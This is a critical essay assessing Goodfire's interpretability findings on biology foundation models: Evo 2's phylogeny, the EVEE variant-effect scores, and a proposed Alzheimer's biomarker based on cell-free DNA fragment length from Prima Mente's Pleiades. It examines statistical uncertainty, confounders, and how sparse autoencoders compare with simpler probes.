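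They also note that the scores in the last row are not strictly comparable, because they measured theirs on the same species they had trained on. That should have raised their score, so it cannot explain the gap and probably hides part of it. The first row is more informative, because cosine distance needs no trained projection or network of neighbours and still shows the largest drop. The problem must therefore have arisen earlier, in the choice of species or in how one of the teams computed the activations. The reproduction was a rushed project, and bugs in its early runs silently produced wrong results, though the team says it found and fixed them. Related bacteria did cluster together, which supports the existence of the pattern, but the reproduction does not settle how strong it is.

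Even if the pattern is as strong as reported, there is also a simpler explanation for it. Genomes differ in overall statistics, such as the share of the letters G and C, how often each short string of letters occurs, and which of several equivalent three-letter codes a species uses most for an amino acid. Related species resemble each other in all of these, so any network whose activations reflect them would place relatives near each other even without representing ancestry. Goodfire tried to separate ancestry from sequence similarity. Averaging over many stretches of each genome prevents the comparison from depending on one shared gene, but it preserves genome-wide statistics. Testing on branches left out when fitting the projection does not rule out this explanation either, because the activations would reflect the same statistics for those branches.

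Evo 2 may also have learned part of the classification from labels. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* notes that one of the datasets Arc trained it on has tags within the DNA, about every 131,000 letters, that name the groups the species belongs to in the database's classification. The tags don't give the distances between groups, but learning which sequences go with which tags could still lead a network to place related species together.

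A stricter test would train the same 10-dimensional projection on a table of short-string frequencies, or on the activations of an untrained copy of Evo 2. If either baseline scored close to 0.98, we could conclude little from the original result about what Evo 2 learned. If both fell far short, the original result would reflect something Evo 2 learned, though possibly from the tags. Researchers would still need to ablate those 10 directions to establish that the model uses them to predict DNA.

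Either way, a biologist would learn little, because Goodfire scored the model by its agreement with a tree that biologists had already built. New information would have to come from species that Evo 2 places somewhere unexpected, if a second look at their genes showed that the existing tree had them in the wrong place.

### Scoring the variants that doctors cannot classify

The work with Mayo Clinic began because doctors often cannot tell whether a genetic variant causes disease. When a child has symptoms of a rare genetic disease, a laboratory sequences the child's DNA and looks up unusual variants in ClinVar, an archive run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. Laboratories, researchers and expert panels submit judgments on whether a variant is harmless (benign) or causes disease (pathogenic), and ClinVar uses stars to show how thoroughly each judgment was reviewed. Roughly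 2 million of its 4.2 million entries are variants of uncertain significance, which give a doctor almost nothing to act on, and a family can wait years for an answer.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, in *Interpretable variant effect prediction*, describe the Evo Variant Effect Explorer (EVEE), which scores all of these variants. It runs the normal and mutated DNA sequences through Evo 2, without changing the model's parameters, and compares the activations. A probe trained on ClinVar's labels turns the difference into a score for how likely the variant is to cause disease. Evo 2's own training data contained no human genetic variation, so the probe builds on what the model learned from the genomes of many species. That knowledge is relevant to disease. The Arc Institute had earlier reported that Evo 2 predicted with over 90% accuracy which mutations in the breast cancer gene BRCA1 were benign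 and which were potentially pathogenic.

A variant changes activations at many positions, and the probe needs a single summary of them. The usual method is to average each activation over all positions. EVEE uses covariance pooling, which records how pairs of activations vary together. For two activations *a* and *b*, the covariance is

*cov(a, b) = mean(a × b) − mean(a) × mean(b)*

Suppose that over four positions *a* is 1, 0, 1, 0. If *b* is also 1, 0, 1, 0, the covariance is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If *b* is 0, 1, 0, 1, it is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Both versions of *b* average 0.5, so ordinary averaging gives the same result for each. In DNA, the difference could be whether a short motif is inside or outside a particular structure. The evidence that this matters comes from MAPS, a sibling project at Goodfire that scores changes to proteins. In ching-goodfire's *MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482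 AUROC*, covariance pooling reached 0.933 on variants from 60 genes, compared with 0.882 for averaging the same activations. The write-up reports a similar gap for Evo 2.

EVEE's probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 ClinVar variants that change a single letter, and 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which it had not trained on. Pearce and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier predictors, including protein models such as AlphaMissense, which covers only missense variants (those that swap one amino acid for another). EVEE can also score changes outside protein-coding regions. The public dataset, *EVEE* (2026), gives about 4,900 probe outputs for each variant. Other free resources are also meant to make such scores readable. One of them, the AlphaGenome Atlas, has a score that combines 16 biological features, as Switzerland Omics (2026) explains.

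### How much of the 0.997 is real?

An AUROC this close to 1 may mean the test was too easy. This can happen when the same gene appears in both the training and the test data, because some genes have mostly pathogenic entries in ClinVar and others mostly benign ones. If two genes had 100 variants each, with 95 pathogenic in the first and 5 in the second, a probe that recognised only which gene a variant belongs to would score an AUROC of 0.95.

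MAPS shows the effect on real data. The researchers never divided related proteins between the training and test sets, and then nearly quadrupled the training data. The AUROC rose from about 0.945 to as much as 0.965 on validation variants, whose protein families were also in the training data. It stayed at about 0.945 on the test variants, whose families were new. The extra 0.02 came from training on the same families and would disappear for a gene the probe had not been trained on.

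Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* says EVEE's method generalises to held-out data but does not explain how the researchers divided the variants. Its companion, ching-goodfire's *MAPS*, calls EVEE's evaluation "homology-aware", meaning it accounts for how closely sequences are related. If so, the researchers knew about the shortcut and tried to block it, and gene identity probably does not explain much of the 0.997.

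The mixture of variant types more likely explains such a high number. A mutation that cuts a protein short usually does damage, and one that leaves the protein unchanged usually does not, so pooling the two kinds gives the probe many easy pairs to rank. In a study of farm animals by Jiang and colleagues, included in Arc's account of Evo 2's first year, Evo 2 separated harmful from harmless variants with an AUROC of 0.921 when the types were mixed, and 0.844 when the researchers compared only variants of the same type. EVEE's team did break its results down by type and reports that the probe beat its rivals throughout. But the MAPS work gives a less favorable comparison on missense variants, where doctors most need help. When Goodfire tested probes on genes absent from their training data, AlphaMissense scored 0.963 and REVEL, another established predictor, scored 0.949, both above every newly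 trained probe, including those that read Evo 2. That benchmark is small, and ching-goodfire concludes that "competitive" is a fairer description than "better".

Goodfire reports that EVEE's probe also works on data from outside ClinVar, namely deep mutational scans of four disease genes (BRCA1, BRCA2, TP53 and LDLR). In these experiments, a laboratory makes many mutations in one gene and measures what each does in cells, so the results don't depend on anyone's clinical judgment. This makes it unlikely that the probe has just learned the habits of ClinVar's contributors, although Goodfire's summary gives no figures for these tests.

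Tests on labelled data can't measure how well EVEE does on the 2 million uncertain variants. Variants get firm labels when the evidence about them is fairly clear, so the test set leans toward easier cases. Even on labelled variants, a predictor with a good AUROC still makes mistakes that would matter in a clinic. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, the MAPS predictor, with an AUROC of 0.948, called 8.7% of benign variants pathogenic and missed 14.6% of the pathogenic ones.

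### What the explanations explain

Each EVEE score comes with an explanation of what the variant might disrupt. To produce this, the researchers trained a second group of probes to detect known features of DNA and proteins, such as splice sites (where the cell cuts introns out), regulatory elements and protein domains. They run these probes on the normal and mutated sequences and compile the differences into a disruption profile. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then uses the profile, the score and facts about the gene to write a paragraph a doctor can read.

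Goodfire had a language model grade the paragraphs for 154 variants with at least three stars on how well they covered the mechanism, how accurate they were and how specific they were. They averaged 3.8 out of 5, against 2.8 for explanations written from basic information about the variant alone. The disease mechanisms behind such well-studied variants are often in the published literature, which the language models may have absorbed in training, but that would help both sets of explanations, so the extra point must come from the disruption profiles. It is less clear whether that point reflects better biology, because a grader that rewards specificity may favour a more detailed text. Agreement on well-understood variants also cannot establish that the explanations are right for the uncertain ones, where there is no answer to compare them with.

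The profile also does not explain why the variant got its score. The score comes from one probe and the profile from others, and they may rely on different information. MAPS tested how much they share, using an earlier protein model. When ching-goodfire tried to predict disease from the profile alone, the AUROC was 0.669. A standard calculation from a similar protein model, which requires no training on disease labels, reached 0.873, and adding the whole profile raised that only to 0.879. The named features lacked most of the information that made a variant look dangerous. Some of the profile's probes were also simpler than their names suggest. The one for active sites, the parts of an enzyme that do its chemical work, scored 0.945, but knowing only which amino acid was present gave 0.919. A mutation can shift that probe's output just by swapping the amino acid. Nobody has published the same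 test for EVEE's own profiles, so it is uncertain how large the problem is there.

Goodfire also acknowledges that these probes, like any others, detect only what somebody has already labelled. The company suggests that sparse autoencoders could fill this gap, which would bring the project back to unnamed features like those in the Arc work. For now, EVEE can propose that a variant disrupts a known kind of site, which may well be new and useful information about the variant, but it cannot propose a new kind of site.

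### One variant reclassified

In October 2026 the newsletter AlphaSignal reported that EVEE had helped to reclassify one of the uncertain variants, MEPE c.209_212del, which deletes four letters from the coding sequence of the gene MEPE. According to the article, which the jobs site Simplify reprints on its page *Goodfire*, EVEE's high ranking of the variant prompted a review of the evidence, and its ClinVar classification then moved from uncertain significance to likely pathogenic, with a link to hearing loss. A likely pathogenic variant can support a diagnosis when the patient's symptoms and family history fit.

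This is useful work if the account is right, but it is hard to tell how much EVEE contributed. Cells read a coding sequence three letters at a time, so deleting four shifts every later group of three and usually ruins the rest of the protein. Any geneticist would find such a deletion suspicious. The uncertainty was presumably about whether damage to MEPE causes disease, which reviewers would have to settle with evidence about patients. EVEE contributed by picking this variant out of 2 million, but a single success doesn't show how good it is at picking. Judging that would require knowing how many other highly ranked variants the reviewers examined and left as they were, and how often a similar review changes the classification of a variant chosen some other way.

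The case is therefore an example of EVEE's predictions being used as intended, not of a discovery from inside a model. It also creates a problem for later tests. ClinVar collects what its contributors submit, and its staff do not independently judge each entry. If contributors start to use EVEE's scores as part of their evidence, some ClinVar labels will reflect those scores, and a future version of EVEE that matches these labels will look more accurate than it is.

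## Did opening Prima Mente's model reveal a new Alzheimer's biomarker?

Goodfire's work on Pleiades, Prima Mente's model, identified patterns in the length of DNA fragments in the blood as a new candidate biomarker. A simple classifier using only those lengths separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy people better than chance would easily explain, but the test covered just 25 people. That is too few to show that fragment length is a better signal than the ones Alzheimer's researchers were already studying. Nobody has yet shown that the disease itself causes the difference.

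### What DNA in the blood can show

When cells die, some of their DNA ends up in the bloodstream in short pieces called cell-free DNA. Its half-life is 15 to 30 minutes, according to *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), so a blood sample mostly reflects cells that died in the past few hours. Researchers at Johns Hopkins told The Pathologist that less than a millilitre of blood is enough to study tens of millions of fragments.

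The fragments have typical lengths because of how cells pack DNA. About 147 base pairs (DNA letters paired across the two strands) wrap around a core of proteins to form a nucleosome, and a linker of about 20 more connects it to the next one. When a cell dies, enzymes cut mostly between nucleosomes, because the proteins shield the DNA wrapped around them. The most common fragment is therefore about 167 base pairs long, one nucleosome plus its linker. A much shorter fragment suggests that an enzyme cut into the DNA that the proteins normally protect.

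Cancer researchers have used fragment length for years. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2012 patent described shorter fragments in cancer patients than in healthy people, and several groups have since built experimental cancer tests based on fragment length. Goodfire calls fragment length a novel class of biomarker, meaning that it is novel for Alzheimer's.

Each type of cell has its own pattern of chemical tags on its DNA, called methylation, so the tags on a fragment can indicate whether it came from a neuron or an immune cell. A disease that kills neurons might release more fragments with neuronal tags, which is one reason Alzheimer's researchers had concentrated on methylation. Methylation is also related to fragment length. Liu and colleagues note that fragments with few tags are generally shorter than fragments with many.

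### From a blood sample to a diagnosis

Prima Mente built Pleiades in three sizes, and Goodfire studied the largest. The training data included cell-free DNA. The model first learned to predict the next token, then to reconstruct sequences. Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues (2025) report in *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* that it can generate realistic cell-free DNA fragments and identify the type of cell a fragment came from.

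To train the model to detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente used blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis of the disease, and the rest were similar in age and sex. The blood samples yielded more than 30 billion DNA fragments. The researchers kept only those from regions of the genome where methylation distinguishes cell types relevant to Alzheimer's.

The diagnostic classifier combines the activations for these fragments in two steps. It first takes something like a weighted average over all the fragments from one region, using weights learned in training, and then does the same over all the regions. This produces one list of numbers per person, which the classifier uses to calculate a probability of Alzheimer's.

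Prima Mente's researchers acknowledged in their preprint that it was hard to tell which biological mechanisms lay behind the predictions, according to the biotechnology newsletter Decoding Bio (*BioByte 127*).

### How Goodfire arrived at fragment length

Goodfire began with probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes accurately predicted a single fragment's methylation and length from its activations, but they were less accurate at predicting which part of the genome it came from.

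It is not very surprising that the probes found fragment length, since length is the number of letters in the input and a model has to track it to generate realistic fragments. A probe might recover length even from an untrained copy of Pleiades, as the Montai team's probes recovered molecular properties from an untrained drug-design network. The probes therefore showed that the diagnostic classifier could use length, but gave little reason to think that it did.

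The sparse autoencoder supplied that reason. Goodfire trained it on the cell-free DNA from Pleiades's original training data, so its features describe DNA fragments in general and don't depend on the 81 people. According to gradient attribution, nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to dominate. This step is the main evidence that the finding came from inside the model.

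A feature that correlates with fragment length may represent something else, such as sparse methylation. Sparsely methylated fragments tend to be short, so a feature that detected them would also correlate with length. An ablation would help check the attribution. Goodfire lists one among the project's steps on its customer page, but its research write-up gives no result for it.

The researchers also examined how Pleiades represents fragments of different lengths. They reduced the activations to the three directions in which fragments varied most, and found that fragments ordered by length lay along a smooth U-shaped curve. They then measured how sharply the curve bends at each point, on the theory that an unusual bend marks lengths the model represents with a different precision. Lengths of about 147 and 167 base pairs stood out, which match the nucleosome without and with its linker.

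Goodfire's write-up is inconsistent about how the curve bends there. In the results section, the bend is smallest around 167, but the discussion describes peaks at 147 and 167. Either way, the curve has no direct connection to Alzheimer's. Fragments of these lengths are common in everybody's blood, so it makes sense that a model trained on cell-free DNA would represent them precisely. The curve was useful mainly for deciding where to divide short fragments from long ones.

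Goodfire then built the simple classifier. The researchers measured fragment length in each region in seven ways, including the average, the median and the share of fragments within a certain size range. The share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core was the most common measure among the 11 measurements selected, which fits the idea that the disease produces abnormally short fragments.

The researchers also found that some of the informative regions lie near genes plausibly linked to Alzheimer's, including known risk genes. This is weak support because Prima Mente had chosen the regions for their relevance to Alzheimer's.

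### What a test on 25 people can establish

The researchers tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate study, the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing (OPTIMA). For comparison, they put measures of methylation and estimates of how many fragments came from each cell type through the same selection process, and they also tried combinations. The last column of the table converts each AUROC into the number of correctly ranked pairs of one patient and one healthy person. It uses the same invented split as before, 12 patients and 13 healthy people, which gives 156 pairs.

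| What the classifier used | AUROC | 95% interval | Correct pairs out of 156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 | 122 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 | 86 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 | 84 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 | 131 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 | 129 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 | 131 |

A classifier with no skill would rank about 78 pairs correctly on average, and would reach 122 or more in about one test out of a hundred. Goodfire tried three kinds of measurement, so if all three were useless, the chance that at least one would do this well is closer to three in a hundred. Fragment length probably carried some real information about who in this group was a patient.

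The claim that length is a better signal than methylation is much less secure. The interval for methylation reaches 0.79, above the score for length. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference, but they are a reason to calculate an interval for the difference itself. Goodfire's write-up gives intervals only for the separate scores.

The published figures allow a rough estimate. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, where the standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. This gives 0.10 for length and 0.13 for methylation. If the two errors were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be

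*√(0.10² + 0.13²) ≈ 0.16*

The gap between the scores is 0.23, so its interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.55, which includes both zero and a very large advantage for length.

The two classifiers' errors may be related, because both were tested on the same 25 people. If both tended to misjudge the same people, the interval would be narrower and might exclude zero. Goodfire could check this with the data it already has by resampling the 25 people, as for the interval of a single score, and recording the gap between the two scores each time.

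A larger sample would be even better. By the same rough calculation, a test would need about 100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.23. If the real gap is only 0.10, which would still matter to a company choosing what to study, the test would need about 500.

The combined classifiers are even harder to interpret. Goodfire says methylation and cell type add to the signal from length, because the score rises from 0.78 to 0.84. That rise means the classifier ranks the patient above the healthy person in nine more of the 156 pairs. A single patient moving up the ranking past nine healthy people would account for the whole gain.

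Goodfire also ran its final classifier on a Parkinson's disease dataset, where it scored 0.51, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.62. The interval is narrower than the others, which suggests that this dataset had at least 100 people. Goodfire takes the result as a sign that the classifier might tell the two diseases apart. The result is at least some evidence that the classifier does not just detect poor health, since poor health should have raised the scores of Parkinson's patients too. But a classifier can also fail on a new dataset because a laboratory prepared the samples differently. To rule that out, Goodfire would need to show that the classifier still recognises Alzheimer's patients from the same dataset.

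### Could something other than Alzheimer's explain the difference?

Goodfire concedes that length may track something other than the disease, and the literature on cell-free DNA offers several possibilities.

Sample handling is the most obvious. Liu and colleagues report that the type of collection tube and the delay before a laboratory separates the plasma from the cells affect fragment lengths, and that in one common type of tube a delay adds DNA from white blood cells. If a clinic processed patients' blood more slowly than volunteers' blood, the two groups would differ for reasons unrelated to the brain.

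Goodfire's researchers tried to reduce this problem by replacing each of a person's measurements with its rank among the 354 regions. A delay that shifted every region equally would not change the ranks. But extra DNA from white blood cells would probably shift some regions more than others, since some were chosen because they distinguish immune cells from other cells.

The test on OPTIMA is a better safeguard, because a quirk in how one study handled its samples should not help a classifier in another study unless both share it. Both groups come from Oxford, so a shared quirk is possible, but it is less likely than a quirk in one group alone.

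Age matters because the distribution of fragment sizes changes as people get older, according to *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, a study of 1,446 people. Prima Mente matched its 81 people for age, so the classifier probably did not learn to detect old age. But the OPTIMA group differed from them in age. If the patients in that group were also older than its healthy members, and ageing changes fragments in roughly the same way as Alzheimer's, the classifier's score there would be too high.

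Other illnesses could have a similar effect. The same study found altered fragments in vascular and inflammatory diseases, and many people with Alzheimer's also have damaged blood vessels. *Cell free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection* (2026), which covered 1,576 people, used fragment patterns to detect liver disease. Goodfire's measures point to an excess of short fragments in Alzheimer's, which stroke, at least, does not seem to explain. In *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients*, stroke patients had a larger share of fragments between 300 and 400 base pairs, while healthy people had a larger share between 75 and 250.

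Work from outside the two companies suggests that cell-free DNA carries signs of Alzheimer's. The study of 1,446 people also reports that fragment analysis detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645, far larger than Goodfire's, although its public summary does not give the accuracy. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease* compared methylation in 35 patients and 35 healthy people. It found 102 positions in the genome where the groups differed, most of which correlated with scores on cognitive and functional tests. This is a reason not to dismiss methylation because of its 0.55 on OPTIMA.

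### Against the full model and p-tau217

Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146* reports that Pleiades detects Alzheimer's from cell-free DNA with an AUROC of about 0.82, close to the simple models' 0.78 and 0.84. These scores may not be comparable, because the Pleiades score seems to come from the 81-person group and the others come from OPTIMA. A classifier usually does better on people from the study it was trained on. It would be more informative to compare Pleiades with the simple classifier on the same 25 people, though even then the confidence intervals would be wide.

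Other published figures for Pleiades are higher. *Prima Mente Decodes Brain Signals With AI Foundation Models*, a customer story by NVIDIA, whose chips Prima Mente used to train the model, gives a score of 0.89 for early detection of Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 0.97 when combined with protein tests. It does not separate the two diseases, which may be why its figure differs from Decoding Bio's. The trade publication GEN reported the 0.89 as an "89% success rate", which is probably a mistake. The score is probably an AUROC, which would mean that the model ranks a patient above a healthy person 89% of the time, not that it diagnoses 89% of people correctly.

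The protein tests are the main competition. The best of them measure p-tau217, a modified form of the protein tau. Its level in the blood rises as amyloid plaques, the protein clumps typical of Alzheimer's, build up in the brain. Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared four blood tests for the disease by September 2026. The first, from May 2025, measures the ratio of p-tau217 to a form of amyloid, and the latest measures p-tau217.

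Blood p-tau217 typically identifies people with these brain changes with an AUROC of about 0.95, well above Goodfire's 0.78. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because studies of p-tau217 usually check it against brain scans or spinal fluid, while Prima Mente's classifier learned from doctors' diagnoses. Those diagnoses are sometimes wrong, so even a perfect test for Alzheimer's would score below 1 against them.

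Fragment length could still be useful if it adds information that p-tau217 lacks. Niki and colleagues argue that DNA and protein measurements complement each other, and cell-free DNA could in principle show which cells are dying, which a tau test does not. But the combination's score of 0.97 is not enough to show that the DNA measurements add information, since p-tau217 alone might have scored nearly as high. Nobody seems to have published how much the 11 length measurements improve on the protein test in the same people.

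### Is it the first major finding of its kind?

Goodfire claims the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The same page describes the classifier as validated on an independent cohort and better than earlier classes of biomarkers. The research write-up is more modest. It calls the work an early proof of concept and the performance on OPTIMA "moderate generalization", and it presents interpretability as a way to decide which hypotheses to test.

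Some of the larger claim holds up. The analysis of Pleiades seems to have changed the researchers' minds, since they expected methylation and ended up with length. The result may well be the first insight extracted from a model and then tested on new patients. Earlier work on biology models had mostly recovered facts already in the databases, and AlphaZero's chess concepts are not natural science. It is still unclear whether ordinary statistics on the same blood samples would have led to the same result, which matters to anyone thinking of paying for the method.

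"Major finding" is harder to defend. The project showed that 11 measurements of fragment length probably predict who has an Alzheimer's diagnosis in one small group, for reasons that remain unknown. A biologist would usually call that a lead. It is also unclear whether Goodfire was first to connect fragment patterns with Alzheimer's. Goodfire wrote that nobody had explored this systematically, but the study of 1,446 people did so in a much larger group, and that study's public record has no date.

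### Has anyone validated it?

In January 2026 Goodfire wrote that validation in larger groups was under way. Its customer page says that the biomarkers are undergoing experimental validation and that a publication will follow. Neither the results from larger groups nor the publication seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

A paper on Pleiades, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, appears in the 2026 programme of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Its abstract covers the model's performance on standard genomics tasks and mentions cell-free DNA, but gives no result for Alzheimer's and does not mention fragment length. The 2025 preprint's abstract had claimed highly accurate detection of the disease. The difference may only reflect what interests a machine-learning audience, but the conference paper's abstract provides no evidence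 for the biomarker.

Eleven months is not a long time for a clinical study, and Prima Mente has projects that could supply the evidence. NVIDIA describes a study, SANDBOX, that is testing Pleiades on patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease at 15 sites in the United Kingdom. Handling would vary much more among samples from that many sites than among samples from Oxford, and the patients would include people whose memory problems have other causes, as they do in a doctor's practice. But SANDBOX tests Pleiades, not the 11 measurements. To test those, Prima Mente would have to apply Goodfire's classifier, with its weights fixed, to the same samples.

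Prima Mente is also collecting both blood and brain tissue in studies that follow people over time, its co-founder Hannah Madan told GEN. These studies could help show whether changes in the brain cause the short fragments in the blood, which Goodfire's data cannot do. The company is also developing a successor, Pleiades 2, which will combine five types of biological data, according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*. The finding about fragment length remains testable after a new model replaces the old one, so another laboratory with enough blood samples could test it without waiting for either company. It would need the list of 11 measurements, their weights, and the details of how Prima Mente prepared its samples.

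## Could the same findings have been reached without opening the model?

Even if the fragment-length result holds up in larger groups, a customer may have no reason to buy similar findings. Ordinary statistics on the same blood samples cost far less than hiring an interpretability company to do research, so hiring one is worth the price only if it leads to something that cheaper methods would have missed or reached much later. In the Alzheimer's project, Goodfire compared several kinds of measurement with one another, but did not compare its researchers with others who worked without the model.

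### A comparison that would answer the question

One way to test this is to give two teams the same data, budget and list of candidate signals, but let only one team look inside the trained model. Either team may add signals to the list. Each commits to a short ranking, and a third party tests the top entries on patients neither team has seen. Looking inside the model helped if the team that did so ranked a signal highly, the signal held up, and the other team missed it.

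The result would be more useful with a third team that could run the model on any input and read the output, but could not see the activations. Without this team, nobody could tell whether an advantage came from having a good model or from looking inside it, and an interpretability company sells only the analysis of the model's internals.

Luck could decide a single contest between a team with access to the model and a team without it. Even if access made no difference, the team that had it would win five contests out of five about 3% of the time, so a convincing record would take at least five datasets on which the teams' results differ. Sellers run such projects anyway, and a customer could add a statistician without model access to each one for a small part of its cost.

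### Did anyone need Pleiades to find fragment length?

Fragment length was already a familiar measure. Goodfire cites a 2019 *Nature* paper on DNA fragmentation in cancer patients, and by 2020 researchers had applied the idea to a brain disease. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* reports fragment lengths measured with ordinary sequencing in 48 patients and 20 healthy people. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* calls length one of the most comprehensively studied properties of these fragments.

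Others have looked for this kind of signal in Alzheimer's, apparently without a foundation model. A review, *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research*, describes a comparison in which patients and healthy people had similar amounts of cell-free DNA but different fragmentation patterns. The study of 1,446 people, *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, used cheap sequencing that reads each part of the genome once or twice on average. It isn't clear whether this work came before Goodfire's, but either way a more direct method existed.

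Goodfire says that studying the model narrowed the search, a process it calls "hypothesis triage". On its customer page, it describes Prima Mente as facing a huge number of possible signals.

The researchers did most of the narrowing without the model, going from 2,478 length measurements to 11 by resampling the 81 people and their diagnoses. Pleiades mattered earlier, when they chose length over other kinds of measurement, but there were few kinds to choose from. The study of 1,446 people lists about seven, including DNA concentration, fragment sizes and the positions of fragment ends. Methylation and cell type bring the total to about nine.

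Choosing correctly among the nine kinds could still be valuable. If only one is any good, following them up in random order would take five attempts on average, so a perfect guide would save four. A $1 million guide would then pay for itself if each wrong attempt cost more than $250,000, as a validation study in several hundred patients might well. But a customer without a guide would first spend a few days on statistics with the data it already had, rather than choose at random.

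Goodfire ran such statistics on length, methylation and cell type, and length scored highest. But the scores it gives for the other two come from the OPTIMA group, which a team still deciding what to pursue should not have used yet. A more useful comparison would use only the original 81 people, holding some back for testing each time. If length already scored highest among them, a statistician could have picked it without Pleiades. If methylation looked just as good among the 81 and then failed on OPTIMA, studying Pleiades led the researchers to a signal they would have missed using statistics on the same people. That second result would be the best evidence yet for the method, and Goodfire has the data to check. It would still be weaker evidence than comparing the methods on a new disease, because everyone involved now knows the answer.

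### What autoencoders find in a random network

Goodfire's case for length over methylation depends on its sparse autoencoder, so it matters how much an autoencoder's features reveal about what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on trained Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. A language model explained 100 features from each autoencoder, then tried to use each explanation to recognise which words activated the feature.

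For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The test could detect some failures, since the scores fell to about chance when the researchers replaced the representation of each word with fresh random noise.

Text has plenty of structure before any network processes it, and random layers may pass much of this on. In the random networks, most features responded to one word or a few. In the trained networks, features became less tied to particular words in later layers, but the explanation scores did not capture this difference. Heap and colleagues argue that a good average explanation score is not enough to show that the features reflect learning. They do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

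Fragment length is also a property of the input, so an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of Pleiades might well produce length features too. This isn't certain, because Simon and Zou's features for biological concepts disappeared when they shuffled their protein model's parameters. Goodfire could run the same control on Pleiades.

Autoencoders may also miss most of what a model represents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so they could check which ones an autoencoder recovered. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, the autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as a success. But BatchTopK, the variant Goodfire used on Pleiades, and two other variants recovered only 7–9% of the true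 features, and nearly all of those they recovered were among the most common. The older TopK rule recovered 43%.

Every DNA fragment in blood has a length, but probably only a small share of the fragments come from dying neurons. If Pleiades represented some rare pattern of methylation on neuronal DNA, the autoencoder could easily have missed it, and attribution ranks only the features the autoencoder found. Length may have dominated partly because autoencoders find that kind of feature easily. Goodfire could check for missed features by measuring how much of the diagnosis depends on the part of the activations that its autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

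Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model, while normal autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. This is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it seems, because some of the restricted ones could still learn a good deal. In one version, each feature's direction could move until its cosine similarity to its random starting point fell to 0.8. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it could then still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction that training pushed it towards.

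### Autoencoders against simpler probes

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether autoencoders help recognise when a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including attempts to get round the chatbot's safeguards that did not appear in training. An ordinary linear probe on the activations scored an AUROC above 0.999 on the new examples. Probes that could use only a few autoencoder features fit the training data but did worse on the new examples. The team had expected these probes to do better there, since a few meaningful features ought to carry over better than thousands of raw numbers. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new examples, so the reconstruction had lost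 some relevant information. The team then gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test that resembles the contest between teams. For each of 113 yes-or-no tasks, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary kinds of probe, then recorded its score on test data. When they repeated the procedure with autoencoder probes added to the choices, they selected one for 14 of the tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Autoencoder probes also did not help on average when data was scarce or unevenly split between yes and no.

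The winning probes in both studies also read activations, so these results are a reason to try simple tools before complicated ones, but not a reason to leave the model closed. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to the DeepMind test because even a perfect autoencoder might not help a probe generalise. But Marks also accepts a conclusion that is worse for the sellers, which is that when an obvious method without interpretability does better at a task, interpretability as a whole is less needed there than people thought.

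A more important reply for biology is that recognising a known concept is not discovery. In the discussion under *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, one participant concedes that the probing results matter little if autoencoders are used only to find unlabelled features. One of the DeepMind researchers similarly told Marks that most good applications are in generating hypotheses.

The DeepMind project contains a small example. The team had taken its harmful and harmless requests from different datasets, and a feature that seemed to detect question marks separated them well. This led the researchers to notice that only the harmless set contained questions. Similarly, a feature could reveal that a hospital's diagnostic model depends on which clinic drew the blood, and the hospital might pay to learn that even if it never got a biomarker. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found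 similar flaws with ordinary probes, so an autoencoder may not be necessary even for this.

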